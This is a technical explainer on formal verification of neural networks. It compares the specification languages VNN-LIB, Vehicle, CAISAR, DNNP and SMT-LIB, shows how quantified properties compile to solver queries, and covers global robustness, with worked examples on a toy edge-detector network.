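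A universal adversarial perturbation over a dataset works in the same way with the order reversed. With epsilon at 0.3 and the earlier dataset of three "edge" images, the property reads:

```
exists d . bounded d and
  (forall x in images . valid (x + d) and score (x + d) ! 0 <= 0)
```

The property expands to one `exists` over d and three sets of conditions, each with its own copy of the network. As before, d = (-0.3, 0.3) is a witness. If x ranged over the whole pixel box instead, the property's wording would hardly change, but Vehicle would not verify it.

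Vehicle also allows quantified variables only in linear expressions, so `x * x` is forbidden. A specification therefore cannot bound the Euclidean length of a perturbation d, which is possible in VNN-LIB 2.0. Vehicle's language has more expressive quantifiers than VNN-LIB but, for verification, less expressive arithmetic.

Both restrictions apply to verification, and the Vehicle language itself allows more. Vehicle can also export a specification to proof assistants, programs in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks it. The manual lists quantifiers over infinite sets as "partially supported" for verification, but fully supported for training and for the four proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Imandra and Isabelle. A user could therefore state surjectivity in Vehicle and export it, but would still have to prove that it holds for the network.

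### CAISAR

CAISAR's language is WhyML, the specification and programming language of the Why3 platform, with additions for networks and vectors. In the style of the examples that Alberti and colleagues give, the robustness property looks roughly like this:

```
goal robust:
  let nn = Model.read_model "edge.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    (0.8:t) .<= x[0] .<= (1.0:t) ->
    (0.0:t) .<= x[1] .<= (0.2:t) ->
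    (nn @@ x)[0] .> (0.0:t)
```

The operator `@@` applies a network to an input, and the dotted comparison signs compare floating-point numbers. The conclusion is positive, as in Vehicle.

The grammar has forall, exists and "not", and allows them to be nested freely. A special form, `CSV.forall_`, quantifies over the rows of a dataset. In the example described earlier, Alberti and colleagues use it as the outer forall. Inside it is a forall over perturbations, and inside that is a forall over labels, which requires the label recorded for each row to score at least as high as every other label. All three quantifiers are universal, so the prefix is a single block, even though the sets of rows and labels are finite and the set of perturbations is infinite.

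A CAISAR goal can also involve several networks. Another example requires the outputs of two networks to be within 0.125 of each other for every input vector of five numbers between 0 and 1. Many verifiers accept only one network, so CAISAR builds part of the specification into the network's graph of operations. This can turn a comparison of two networks into one larger network that outputs their difference, which automates the merging that users of VNN-LIB 1.0 did by hand.

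Which goals a verifier can handle depends on more than the grammar. Alberti and colleagues describe translations to nine verification tools and note that many high-level specifications must be rewritten before those tools can accept them. According to CAISAR's release notes, version 0.2 in 2023 added VNN-LIB output for the verifiers nnenum and α,β-CROWN and a translation of ONNX networks into SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose solvers; these two routes suit different goals.

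A tool can express a goal with a single forall block in VNN-LIB by negating it. It can also express a goal with only an exists, but it must then skip the negation and treat sat as success. A goal with nested infinite quantifiers of both kinds has no equivalent in VNN-LIB, so the tool cannot pass it unchanged to a verifier that reads only that format. In principle, the tool could translate such a goal to SMT-LIB, which has both quantifiers, but the solver would have to be able to handle the resulting query.

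Anyone who needs such a goal may want to try it on a tiny network first. For the edge detector, surjectivity onto the scores from -0.5 to 0.5 is a suitable test because it has a short proof by hand. If the solver returns an error or "unknown" on this test, it is unlikely to handle the same goal for a real image classifier.

### DNNP

DNNV, a framework by David Shriver and colleagues, translates one property into the input formats of several verifiers. Its property language, DNNP, uses Python syntax. A typical robustness property looks like this, with N for the network, x for the original image and `x_` for the perturbed one:

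```
Forall(
    x_,
    Implies(
        x - epsilon <= x_ <= x + epsilon,
        argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x)),
    ),
)
```

The function `argmax` returns the position of the highest score, which is the predicted label. The outermost part of the property is a forall, so DNNP's syntax does include a quantifier, contrary to the claim that it has none. The formats into which DNNV translates the property lack quantifiers, but so does the VNN-LIB that Vehicle produces.

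### SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB serves solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which work on logical formulas about numbers and other kinds of data. It lets a writer put forall and exists inside each other to any depth. This is the surjectivity property for the edge detector, limited to valid images and possible scores:

```
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))
(define-fun s ((x1 Real) (x2 Real)) Real
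  (- (+ (relu (- x1 x2)) (relu (- x2 x1))) 0.5))

(assert
  (forall ((y Real))
    (=> (and (<= (- 0.5) y) (<= y 0.5))
        (exists ((x1 Real) (x2 Real))
          (and (<= 0.0 x1 1.0)
               (<= 0.0 x2 1.0)
               (= (s x1 x2) y))))))
(check-sat)
```

Every variable in the assertion is quantified, so the solver has no values to assign. The answer `sat` therefore means that the statement is true, and there is no need to negate it. The documentation of Z3, a widely used SMT solver, likewise gives a `forall` followed by an `exists` as an example of a formula Z3 supports.

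Robustness needs only the forall, which can also be expressed in two ways. If the specification asserts the forall directly, sat means that the network is robust. If it instead asserts the constraints on a counterexample, with x1 and x2 as free variables, as in VNN-LIB, then unsat means that the network is robust. SMT-LIB distinguishes these two styles in the names of its logics, which begin with "QF" if they exclude quantifiers.

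VNN-LIB 1.0 began as a subset of SMT-LIB, according to Ladner and colleagues, and the subset omits quantifiers, among other features. The other large difference is where the network is stored. The SMT-LIB file above contains the entire network as two definitions, which is practical for two pixels but awkward for a classifier with millions of weights. Roy and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB deliberately keeps the network in a separate file so that verifiers can work on the same file that runs in deployment. An SMT solver that receives the network as a formula has to recover the layered structure that a specialised verifier uses from the start.

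An SMT solver may accept a quantified formula but then return "unknown" or run out of time. When Vehicle rejects a formula, it does so before any computation and identifies the quantifiers responsible.

The table compares the languages on these points. "Alternation" here means an alternation between quantifiers that both have infinite ranges.

| Language | forall | exists | Finite ranges | Several network copies | Can alternation be written? | Can the backends check it? |
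| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | Only by negating the property | Implicit | Written out by hand | Only after merging them into one network | No | No |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Only by negating the property | Implicit, over all inputs | Written out by hand | Yes | No | No |
| Vehicle | Yes | Yes | Expanded automatically | Yes | Yes, and exported to proof assistants | Not with a verifier |
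| CAISAR | Yes | Yes | Built-in form for datasets | Yes | Yes | Not through VNN-LIB; through SMT-LIB it depends on the solver |
| SMT-LIB | Yes | Yes | Written out by hand | Yes, with the network as a formula | Yes | Depends on the solver and the size of the network |

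## Turning a quantified property into solver queries

A Vehicle property can use forall and a perturbation variable d. A compiler has to remove both, without changing the property's meaning, before it can write a VNN-LIB query. Daggitt and colleagues published the first algorithm that does this for general specifications and implemented it in Vehicle. DNNV and CAISAR also translate properties, but their algorithms are unpublished, and according to Daggitt and colleagues, both tools avoid the hard part of the translation by limiting what a user can write.

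The algorithm produces a query tree whose inner nodes are "and" and "or". Each leaf is either a constant (true or false) or a list of queries, which is satisfiable if at least one of its queries is. A leaf can carry a negation mark, which reverses its result.

### Where the alternation error comes from

The compiler works through a property from the outside in. Until it meets a quantifier, it copies each "and" and "or" into the tree and pushes each "not" inwards. An exists becomes an ordinary leaf. For a forall, the compiler negates the condition, treats the result as an exists, and marks the leaf as negated. The robustness of the edge detector changes like this:

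```
forall d . bounded d and valid (image + d) => score (image + d) ! 0 > 0

not (exists d . bounded d and valid (image + d)
                and score (image + d) ! 0 <= 0)
```

An implication fails only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so the query keeps the premise and negates the conclusion. The outer "not" is recorded as the mark on the leaf, so it does not appear in the query.

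Once the compiler is inside an exists, it follows a second set of rules:

```
e1 or e2       join the two lists of queries
e1 and e2      combine each query in one list with each in the other
not e          push the "not" inwards, then continue
exists v . e   remove v in the same way as the outer variable
forall v . e   stop with AlternatingQuantifiersError
```

The last rule is the exact point at which Vehicle rejects a mixed property. A property that starts with exists and continues with forall reaches it directly. Surjectivity starts with forall, so it gets there after one negation:

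```
forall y . exists x . f x == y
exists y . not (exists x . f x == y)      negated, as for any forall
exists y . forall x . f x != y            "not" pushed inwards: error
```

Two nested foralls cause no trouble, since negating the property turns both into exists. Finite quantifiers cause none either, because Vehicle has already expanded them.

The published rule is slightly stricter than logic requires. For example, "some valid image scores at least 0.4, and every valid image scores at most 0.5" can be written with the second half inside the scope of the exists. The two halves are independent because the inner forall never mentions the outer variable, but the compiler still stops when it finds a forall inside an exists. Moving the second half outside that scope fixes this, because the "and" then sits above both quantifiers and becomes a node of the tree.

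Finding the offending quantifier can be difficult. *Vehicle* (2024), an overview of the whole system, mentions specifications of more than 300 lines, in which a quantifier may be hidden behind several helper functions. Vehicle therefore runs its type-checker a second time, with rules that track quantifiers instead of ordinary types, and uses the resulting derivation to explain where the alternation arose. *Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers* presents the technique.

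### Removing the user's variables

Next, for each place where the property applies the network to an expression, the compiler creates a fresh input variable x and a fresh output variable y. It replaces the application with y and records an equation setting x equal to the expression. The query now contains both network variables and user variables such as d, and the user variables must be eliminated.

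A small example from the paper shows why this takes work. The network f has two inputs, and the user describes them through two other quantities:

```
exists a0 a1 . a0 > 0 and a1 > 0 and f [a0 + a1, a0 - a1] > 0
```

SMT-LIB lets a file declare as many variables as it likes. A compiler can declare a0 and a1 next to the network's variables, write down the equations, and leave the rest to the solver:

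```
(assert (> a0 0.0))
(assert (> a1 0.0))
(assert (> y 0.0))
(assert (= x0 (+ a0 a1)))
(assert (= x1 (- a0 a1)))
```

VNN-LIB has no way to declare a0. Daggitt and colleagues explain the restriction by the way most verifiers reach large networks, which is to push whole sets of inputs through the layers, and such methods work on the network's own inputs and outputs. So the compiler has to solve the equations itself. Adding them gives a0 = 0.5 (x0 + x1), and subtracting them gives a1 = 0.5 (x0 - x1). Substituting these leaves only network variables:

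```
(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

An MNIST image produces 784 equations. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method, takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of variables, so one image would take roughly 480 million. The algorithm avoids this by treating an image as a single unit for as long as possible. It rearranges x == image + d into d == x - image in one step, regardless of the number of pixels. If no such equation exists for the whole array, it tries the rows, and then the individual entries.

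A user variable may not correspond one-to-one with the network's inputs. Suppose a single number b brightens both pixels of the image (0.9, 0.1) equally, so the network's inputs are x0 = 0.9 + b and x1 = 0.1 + b. The first equation gives b = x0 - 0.9, and substituting this into the second gives x1 = x0 - 0.8. This constraint stays in the query and restricts the search to a line through the square of permitted images.

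The reverse case is harder. If the user splits the perturbation into sensor noise d and a lighting change e, each limited to 0.05 per pixel, the only equation is x == image + d + e. Solving it for one variable leaves no equation to solve for the other, so the published algorithm stops with a second error, `UninvertableInput`. *Vehicle* also lists Fourier-Motzkin elimination among the compiler's methods. This removes a variable from inequalities by comparing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds, and here it would leave the correct condition that x differs from the image by at most 0.1 per pixel. A release may therefore accept or reject the two-variable version, depending on which method it uses. Writing a single perturbation with a bound of 0.1 works with either method.

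The last cleaning step removes duplicate copies of the network. Each occurrence of the network in a property produces its own copy, so a property that mentions `score (image + d)` twice initially has two. Every extra copy can increase the verifier's running time exponentially. Comparing the text of the applications isn't enough to find duplicates, because f(u) and f(v) are also equal when another part of the property requires u == v. The compiler therefore waits until the user variables are gone, then groups the copies whose inputs must be equal under the remaining equations and keeps one from each group. In the paper's main example, this reduces four copies to two. However, the part of VNN-LIB 2.0 that the algorithm targets omits the `equal-to` clause, so the query doesn't declare that the two remaining copies are the same network. Roy and colleagues expect that information to make verifiers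 much faster.

### The edge detector, compiled by hand

With epsilon = 0.1 and the image (0.9, 0.1), the whole process fits in a few lines:

```
negate      exists d . -0.1 <= d0 <= 0.1  and  -0.1 <= d1 <= 0.1
              and 0 <= 0.9 + d0 <= 1  and  0 <= 0.1 + d1 <= 1
              and score (image + d) ! 0 <= 0

name        x == image + d,  and the last condition becomes  y0 <= 0

solve       d == x - image

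substitute  -0.1 <= x0 - 0.9 <= 0.1  and  -0.1 <= x1 - 0.1 <= 0.1
              and 0 <= x0 <= 1  and  0 <= x1 <= 1  and  y0 <= 0

simplify    0.8 <= x0 <= 1  and  0 <= x1 <= 0.2  and  y0 <= 0
```

The tree is a single negated leaf whose one query is the VNN-LIB file we wrote by hand earlier. The query is unsat, so the property is true.

At epsilon = 0.2, the verifier returns x = (0.7, 0.3), and Vehicle translates this back through the solved equation to d = (-0.2, 0.2), the perturbation the user asked about. The translation matters more when the network's inputs have no obvious meaning. *Vehicle* gives the example of a controller that keeps a car on the road in a crosswind. The specification is in metres, and a normalisation step (x + 4) / 8 turns each sensor reading into a number between 0 and 1. Permitted readings from -3.25 to 3.25 metres become inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625 in the query.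 If the verifier returned the input 0.5, the user would see a reading of 0 metres.

According to its manual, Vehicle stores the result of compilation in a folder containing the numbered query files, a plan for combining their answers, and hashes of the specification, networks and datasets. After verification, the folder also contains the truth value and any counterexamples or witnesses. The `validate` command recomputes the hashes, so someone who is told that a network is verified can check that the files haven't changed since. However, according to the manual, Vehicle doesn't detect changes made to a network file while verification is running.

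### What compilation costs

Daggitt and colleagues timed the compiler on a laptop processor, averaging over ten runs and excluding type-checking. All ten ACAS Xu properties compiled to 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. For two other specifications, standard robustness and monotonicity (which compares two copies of a network), compile time grew linearly as they increased the number of network inputs from 100 to 6,000. No compiler could scale better than this, because the number of assertions it has to write also grows linearly.

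To test whether solving for whole images at once made compilation practical, they forced the compiler to break every comparison into single entries. Robustness then became impractical to compile even for fairly small networks, because by their worst-case formula a 28 by 28 image takes at least about 640,000 steps, compared with 784 when one equation determines the whole array.

These figures cover the typical specification, in which the user adds a perturbation to an image and passes the sum to the network. A property that rearranges individual pixels may trigger the compiler's slow case. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are within the range of sizes tested, but the largest images in the competition have 150,528 values, 25 times the number of inputs to the largest network in the experiment. The times also exclude the verifier, which usually does far more work than the compiler.

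### How one property becomes hundreds of queries

It is better to put the forall over a dataset outside the forall over perturbations. Each image then gets its own leaf, and n images produce n independent queries with one network copy each. The opposite order means the same, but it puts all n network applications under one quantifier, so the compiler can no longer treat them as separate problems.

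Disjunctions also multiply the queries. Negating "the label is still 7", for example, gives a nine-part "or", so splitting every "or" for 100 digits gives 900 queries. According to the manual, "and" below a forall, "or" below an exists, and "if" all have this effect, and verifiers often cannot handle disjunction at all. The car controller's output, for instance, has to stay strictly between two limits, so the property compiles to two queries, one for each limit.

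The number of cases grows much faster when "exists" comes first. Suppose we ask for one perturbation that changes the labels of three given digits. Each digit contributes an "or" with nine parts, and we join the three with "and". The rule for "and" creates a case for every way of choosing one part from each digit, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 cases. With ten digits there are about 3.5 billion.

The current algorithm reduces the number of query files by merging cases that share the same solution for the user variables. The nine ways for a 7 to lose its label all have d == x - image, so they can go into one query containing an "or". However, a verifier that accepts the "or" still has to rule out every case. Daggitt and colleagues leave the growth from disjunctions out of their analysis of compile time because, they argue, solving so many queries would take far longer than producing them.

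### Reading the answers

The same answer from a verifier has opposite meanings under the two quantifiers:

| Answer | The property is a forall (the query negates it) | The property is an exists (the query states it) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sat | False, and the returned input is a counterexample | True, and the returned input is a witness |
| unsat | True | False |
| unknown, timeout or crash | Undecided | Undecided |

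Vehicle applies this table automatically, but its `verify` command currently runs only one verifier, Marabou. Users can export VNN-LIB files for other verifiers but then have to combine the answers themselves.

When a property under one forall becomes a list of queries, a single sat result refutes it, and proving it requires every query to be unsat. The same applies to a dataset: if 97 of 100 images give unsat and three time out, "all 100 are robust" is undecided, though the 97 images are still proved robust individually. If one of the three later turns out to be sat, the property is false regardless of the other two.

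An unknown result is not evidence, even partial evidence, that the network satisfies or violates the property. The competition's scoring discourages tools from guessing instead of reporting unknown. Ladner and colleagues describe a scale on which a correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones.

A sat answer is also easier for others to check than an unsat answer, because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. When tools disagree in the competition, the one that reports a violation has to supply such an input, and the organisers compute the output themselves instead of trusting the value in the tool's file.

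It also depends on the compiler, since a translation mistake could produce an unsat query that doesn't match the property. Daggitt and colleagues argue step by step that their algorithm preserves meaning, provided the equation solver is sound for the number type in use, but they leave a formal proof to future work. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) accept the same dependence when they pass Vehicle's results to proof assistants, so proofs that use those results also rely on the compiler.

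### Correct answers to the wrong query

A verifier's correct answer can still be misleading if the query doesn't match the property. Three mistakes account for much of this risk, and each leaves detectable signs.

The first mistake is negating the property incorrectly. If the writer forgets the negation and the solver answers sat, the mistake is easy to spot because the network labels the returned input correctly. If the writer negates the premise as well as the conclusion, the solver searches for an image that is outside the permitted range and has the wrong label. For the edge detector at epsilon = 0.1, the grey image (0.5, 0.5) satisfies this query, and comparing it with the original exposes the mistake because each pixel has changed by 0.4.

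An unsat answer gives no input to inspect, so the query has to be checked another way. Setting epsilon to 0 leaves the original image as the only candidate. If the network classifies that image correctly, the correct query is unsat, while a query missing the negation is sat. Setting epsilon to 1 permits every valid image, so the correct query should then be sat unless the classifier gives them all the same label. Vehicle negates the property itself, so the more likely mistake there is copying a conclusion from a VNN-LIB file, where it is already negated.

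Strict inequalities cause a subtler problem, because they matter only at a tie. At epsilon = 0.15, the edge detector's only counterexample is the tie at (0.75, 0.25). The solver finds it if the query correctly ends in `(<= Y[0] 0.0)`, but returns unsat if the query ends in `(< Y[0] 0.0)`, so a classifier that isn't robust passes as verified. The two versions agree at every other epsilon, so ordinary tests are unlikely to catch the error. The writer can detect it by swapping `<` for `<=` and checking whether the answer changes.

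The opposite mistake can produce a false counterexample. The image (0.6, 0.4) is "flat", and at epsilon = 0.15 it stays "flat" under every perturbation, but a query that ends in `(>= Y[0] 0.0)` returns (0.75, 0.25) as a counterexample. When in doubt about a forall property, the non-strict comparison is safer because it can produce a false counterexample but never a false proof. It is riskier for an exists property, where it can produce a false witness.

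Even when a query is correct, rounding can change the result of a tie. The 2026 competition used a single fixed version of the software that recomputes the outputs. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

The third mistake is a precondition that no input meets, such as the earlier mismatch between brightness levels and a validity condition of 0 to 1. For the image (230, 25) and epsilon = 0.1, the query becomes:

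```
229.9 <= x0 <= 230.1  and  0 <= x0 <= 1
  and 24.9 <= x1 <= 25.1  and  0 <= x1 <= 1
  and y0 <= 0
```

The first line alone is contradictory, so the query is unsat for any network. A forall property is then vacuously true, and an exists property is false. Both results can look like evidence of robustness, since "every perturbation keeps the label" is true and "some perturbation changes the label" is false.

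One sign that no image satisfies the precondition is that the property stays true when its conclusion is reversed. "Every permitted image is an edge" and "every permitted image is flat" are then both true. An unusually fast proof is another hint, though easy properties are also proved quickly.

The remedy is a separate exists query on the precondition alone, which ought to be sat. In a VNN-LIB file, this means copying the query and deleting the assertions about the output. In Vehicle, the obvious version has a snag. `exists d . bounded d and valid (image + d)` never applies the network, so the published algorithm has no equation from which to solve for d and would stop with an error. Adding a condition that every score meets supplies the equation:

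```
@property
notEmpty : Bool
notEmpty = exists d . bounded d and valid (image + d) and
  (score (image + d) ! 0 > 0 or score (image + d) ! 0 <= 0)
```

Verifiers for ordinary software automate the same idea. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a blockchain program verifier, describes an option that checks each rule twice, the second time with `assert false` in place of its assertions. If the second run also succeeds, the first proved nothing. The solver query negates the assertion, and the negation of "false" is "true", so the second run checks only whether any input meets the precondition.

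For local robustness, the check doesn't need a verifier, because the zero perturbation is always within the bound and the precondition is therefore non-empty whenever the original image is valid. Preconditions that involve another network, such as "the detector reports a stop sign", do need a verifier. A sat answer then shows only that some input in the range satisfies the precondition, and that input may be noise, so the writer should also evaluate the precondition on a few real photographs that it is meant to cover.

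## Quantifying over all images and all perturbations

Most of the robustness queries so far started from one fixed image, so their answers say nothing about the next image the network receives. To cover that one too, the specification has to quantify over the image as well as the perturbation:

```
forall x . forall d .
  valid x and bounded d and valid (x + d)
    =>  x and x + d get the same label
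```

Researchers call a property that quantifies over all images and all perturbations global robustness. Both quantifiers are universal, so they form a single block, and a verifier can in principle search for one image and one perturbation that violate the property. In this form, however, the property is false for every useful classifier.

### Why the plain version always fails

For the edge detector, the property was false at epsilon = 0.3, and a smaller epsilon doesn't make it true. On a path from (1, 0), which is an edge, to the flat image (0.5, 0.5), with each pixel changing by 0.1 per step, the first four scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and -0.1. The label therefore changes between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), which differ by 0.1 per pixel. With epsilon = 0.001 the path has more steps, but the label still has to change at one of them. The images (0.7505, 0.2495) and (0.7495, 0.2505) are a counterexample.

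The same walk works for any classifier that gives two different labels within a connected range, meaning one where any image can be reached from any other by arbitrarily small steps. The whole pixel box is connected, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies the property there. This is why Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call the plain property unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier. If the range is instead made of separate pieces with gaps wider than epsilon, and the perturbed image has to stay in the range, each piece can have its own label without violating the property.

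### Adding a confidence condition

The counterexamples lie near the boundary between two labels, where a sensible network ought to be unsure. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require a stable label only for images that the network classifies with confidence above some threshold. In the edge detector, the distance of the score from zero can serve as the confidence:

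```
forall x . forall d .
  valid x and bounded d and valid (x + d) and |s(x)| > t
    =>  x and x + d get the same label
```

With epsilon = 0.1, a perturbation changes the difference between the pixels by at most 0.2. The property holds at t = 0.2 because a confident edge has a difference above 0.7, which stays above 0.5, and a confident flat image has a difference below 0.3, which stays below 0.5. The property fails at t = 0.1 because the image (0.8, 0.15) has a difference of 0.65 and a score of 0.15, and the perturbation (-0.1, 0.1) changes it to (0.7, 0.25), which is flat because its difference is 0.45.

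The repair weakens the property. At t = 0.2, the condition excludes every image whose pixels differ by 0.3 to 0.7, which is 40% of the pixel box by area. The threshold has to grow with epsilon, and at epsilon = 0.25 it reaches 0.5, the edge detector's maximum confidence. The property is then true only because no image meets its premise.

This is easy to miss when a specification states confidence as a probability. Classifiers commonly use softmax to turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. If "flat" has a constant score of 0 and "edge" has the score s(x), a score 0.2 away from zero gives a confidence of about 0.55, and the maximum distance of 0.5 gives 0.62. "Robust above confidence 0.75" is therefore trivially true of the edge detector at any epsilon, because no image reaches that confidence. Athavale and colleagues warned in 2024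 that low-confidence networks pass this way. A report of global robustness should state how many test images exceed the threshold.

Athavale and colleagues (2026) weaken the property further by counting a change of label as a violation only if the network is confident about both images. They call this the symmetric version. For the edge detector with epsilon = 0.1, it holds at t = 0.1, where the original version fails. At this threshold, a confident edge has a difference above 0.6 and a confident flat image has a difference below 0.4, and no permitted perturbation changes the difference enough to turn one into the other. The threshold excludes only 20% of the pixel box.

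The label-free version of robustness, which requires that a score change by at most delta, also extends to all images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one chosen score. The edge detector satisfies it over the whole pixel box with epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0.2, with no confidence condition. This implies the label-based property with a confidence threshold of 0.2, since a score more than 0.2 from zero cannot cross zero if it changes by at most 0.2. With more than two labels, every score can change by delta, so the top label's lead can shrink by 2 delta and the threshold has to double.

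### Two copies in one query

Local robustness needs only one copy of the network because the fixed image's label is a known constant. For global robustness, the image is unknown, so the query must apply the network to both x and x + d. Cordeiro and colleagues classify global robustness as a hyperproperty, a term that usually means a property relating several runs of a program.

In VNN-LIB 1.0, such a query requires merging the two copies into one model file. For the edge detector, the merged network has four inputs, four ReLUs and two scores. It can take x and d as inputs and compute x + d in an extra layer, which reduces the conditions on x and d to simple bounds. However, Roy and colleagues point out that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between the copies, because nothing in the file marks the two halves as the same network.

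VNN-LIB 2.0 keeps the copies separate and states how they are related, so a solver can share bounds between them. After the version line, the query for confident edges is:

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)
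             (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)
             (>= U[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.1) (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[1] U[1]) 0.1) (<= (- U[1] X[1]) 0.1)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.2))
(assert (<= V[0] 0.0))
```

A second query covers confident flat images and ends with the constraints `(< Y[0] -0.2)` and `(> V[0] 0.0)`. Both queries are unsatisfiable, so the property holds. If 0.2 is changed to 0.1, the first query becomes satisfiable, and one solution is X = (0.8, 0.15) and U = (0.7, 0.25).

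Most verifiers cannot handle softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replace the query's confidence threshold p with the linear condition that the top score exceeds every other score by at least ln(p / (1 - p)), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.9. With two labels, the two conditions are equivalent except when the confidence is exactly p. With more labels, the linear condition also admits some images whose confidence is slightly below p, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false proof.

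The `equal-to` line requires the user to supply the same model file for both declarations, and their inputs and outputs must have the same types and sizes. A declaration cannot refer to another one that itself contains such a line, so a third copy would have to refer to `first`, not `second`. The related `isomorphic-to` line is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining or quantisation (storing the weights with less precision). It allows the number types to differ.

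The edge detector shows why the link between the copies matters. If a verifier calculates the possible scores of each copy separately, each score can be anywhere from -0.5 to 0.5. The verifier then cannot rule out 0.5 in one copy and -0.5 in the other, so it cannot prove the property for any t below 1. If it instead tracks the difference between corresponding neurons, it can prove more. The pixels differ by at most 0.1, so the input to each ReLU differs by at most 0.2. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so adding the two ReLUs gives scores that differ by at most 0.4, which proves the property for t = 0.4. To prove it for t = 0.2, the verifier must also use the fact that the input to one ReLU rises when the input to the other falls. The linear bounds that Fukuda and colleagues describe, which relate each neuron's output difference to its input difference, are enough for this.

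### What verifiers have proved

Athavale and colleagues published the first automated method for the confidence-based property in 2024. They paired the network with a copy of itself and ran Marabou on the pair. Their four networks had up to 50 neurons each and classified records about people, not images. On a network that rates credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large perturbations. A binary search found that threshold in 45 seconds.

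They also report that the other three networks were robust for confidence above 0.5, with proofs that took 50 seconds or less. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because two of these networks have only two labels. With two labels, the winning probability is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only ties. By the walking argument, a two-label network that passes at that threshold almost certainly gives a single label throughout each connected part of its input range.

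Their approximation of softmax limited the method to networks with few labels. The approximation error is zero for two labels, about 0.17 for three, and, by their formula, 0.5 for ten, which is far too large for a digit classifier.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) analyses image classifiers with between 20 and 2,077 neurons over the whole pixel box. Its tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest confidence at which the property holds, where confidence is the top score's lead over the next highest. It encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 that records whether each ReLU is active. If the search runs out of time, VHAGaR still returns a lower bound on the threshold from a counterexample and an upper bound from a proof.

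For the largest network, trained on MNIST, with epsilon = 0.05, VHAGaR narrowed the threshold to 25% of the highest confidence the network can reach, taking about five minutes on average for each pair of labels. On an MNIST network with only 550 neurons and the same epsilon, it ran for the full three hours allowed and narrowed the threshold only to between 23% and 44%, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. Marabou, run with a binary search, gave upper bounds on the threshold that averaged more than 100% for every network and perturbation tested, so in most cases it proved nothing useful.

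The definition used by VHAGaR includes images exactly at the threshold, whereas Athavale and colleagues require confidence above it. This difference determines whether the edge detector satisfies the property at a threshold of 0.2, because the image (0.85, 0.15) scores exactly 0.2 and can be perturbed to the tie at (0.75, 0.25).

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the method to other inputs and larger networks. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies the confidence-based property to inputs encoded as binary vectors, so both quantifiers range over finite sets. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe, a tool that tracks the two copies and their difference together. By their count, the 2024 method had handled at most 15 ReLUs, whereas TwoSafe verified a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. The proof took 1.4 seconds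 with readings scaled from -1 to 1, epsilon = 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6. The network was trained with a technique known to make verification easier, which may have helped.

On the same network, with epsilon = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved the symmetric version in 11 seconds but reached no answer on the original within two hours. Deeper networks are harder to verify. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs in six layers, over part of its input range, a proof at epsilon = 0.001 took three minutes for a threshold of 0.99 and nearly two hours for 0.7.

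Fukuda and colleagues returned to images with a tool called SABRE, tested on networks of up to 9,518 neurons. SABRE splits a hard problem into cases according to whether the difference between two corresponding neurons is positive or negative. Of 817 problems, an earlier method without splitting solved 115 and SABRE solved another 204. On the largest network, the two together solved 50 of 156 problems. "Global" has a narrow meaning in these results. For image networks, a proof covers every pair of images within a small box around one seed image, at most 12/256 per pixel in each direction, with epsilon at most 3/256. Of the four verification tools described here, only VHAGaR covered the entire pixel box of an image classifier.

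### Monotonicity, fairness and non-interference

Several other properties compare two runs of one network in the same way. Wurm defines three of them, each with a single universal block. They differ in how the second input depends on the first and in what the two outputs must satisfy. The edge detector violates all three:

| Property | Second input | Requirement | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
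| Monotonicity in the first pixel | x1 is higher, x2 is the same | The score doesn't fall | (0, 1) scores 0.5, but (0.5, 1) scores 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness for the first pixel | x1 becomes 1 - x1, x2 is the same | The label is the same | (1, 0) is an edge, but (0, 0) is flat |
| Non-interference with a secret second pixel | x1 is the same, x2 is arbitrary | The scores are equal | (1, 0) scores 0.5, but (1, 1) scores -0.5 |

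A property that fails in general can hold under an extra condition. For example, the score is monotone in the first pixel when both images satisfy x1 >= x2. A VNN-LIB query can include this condition as a linear constraint.

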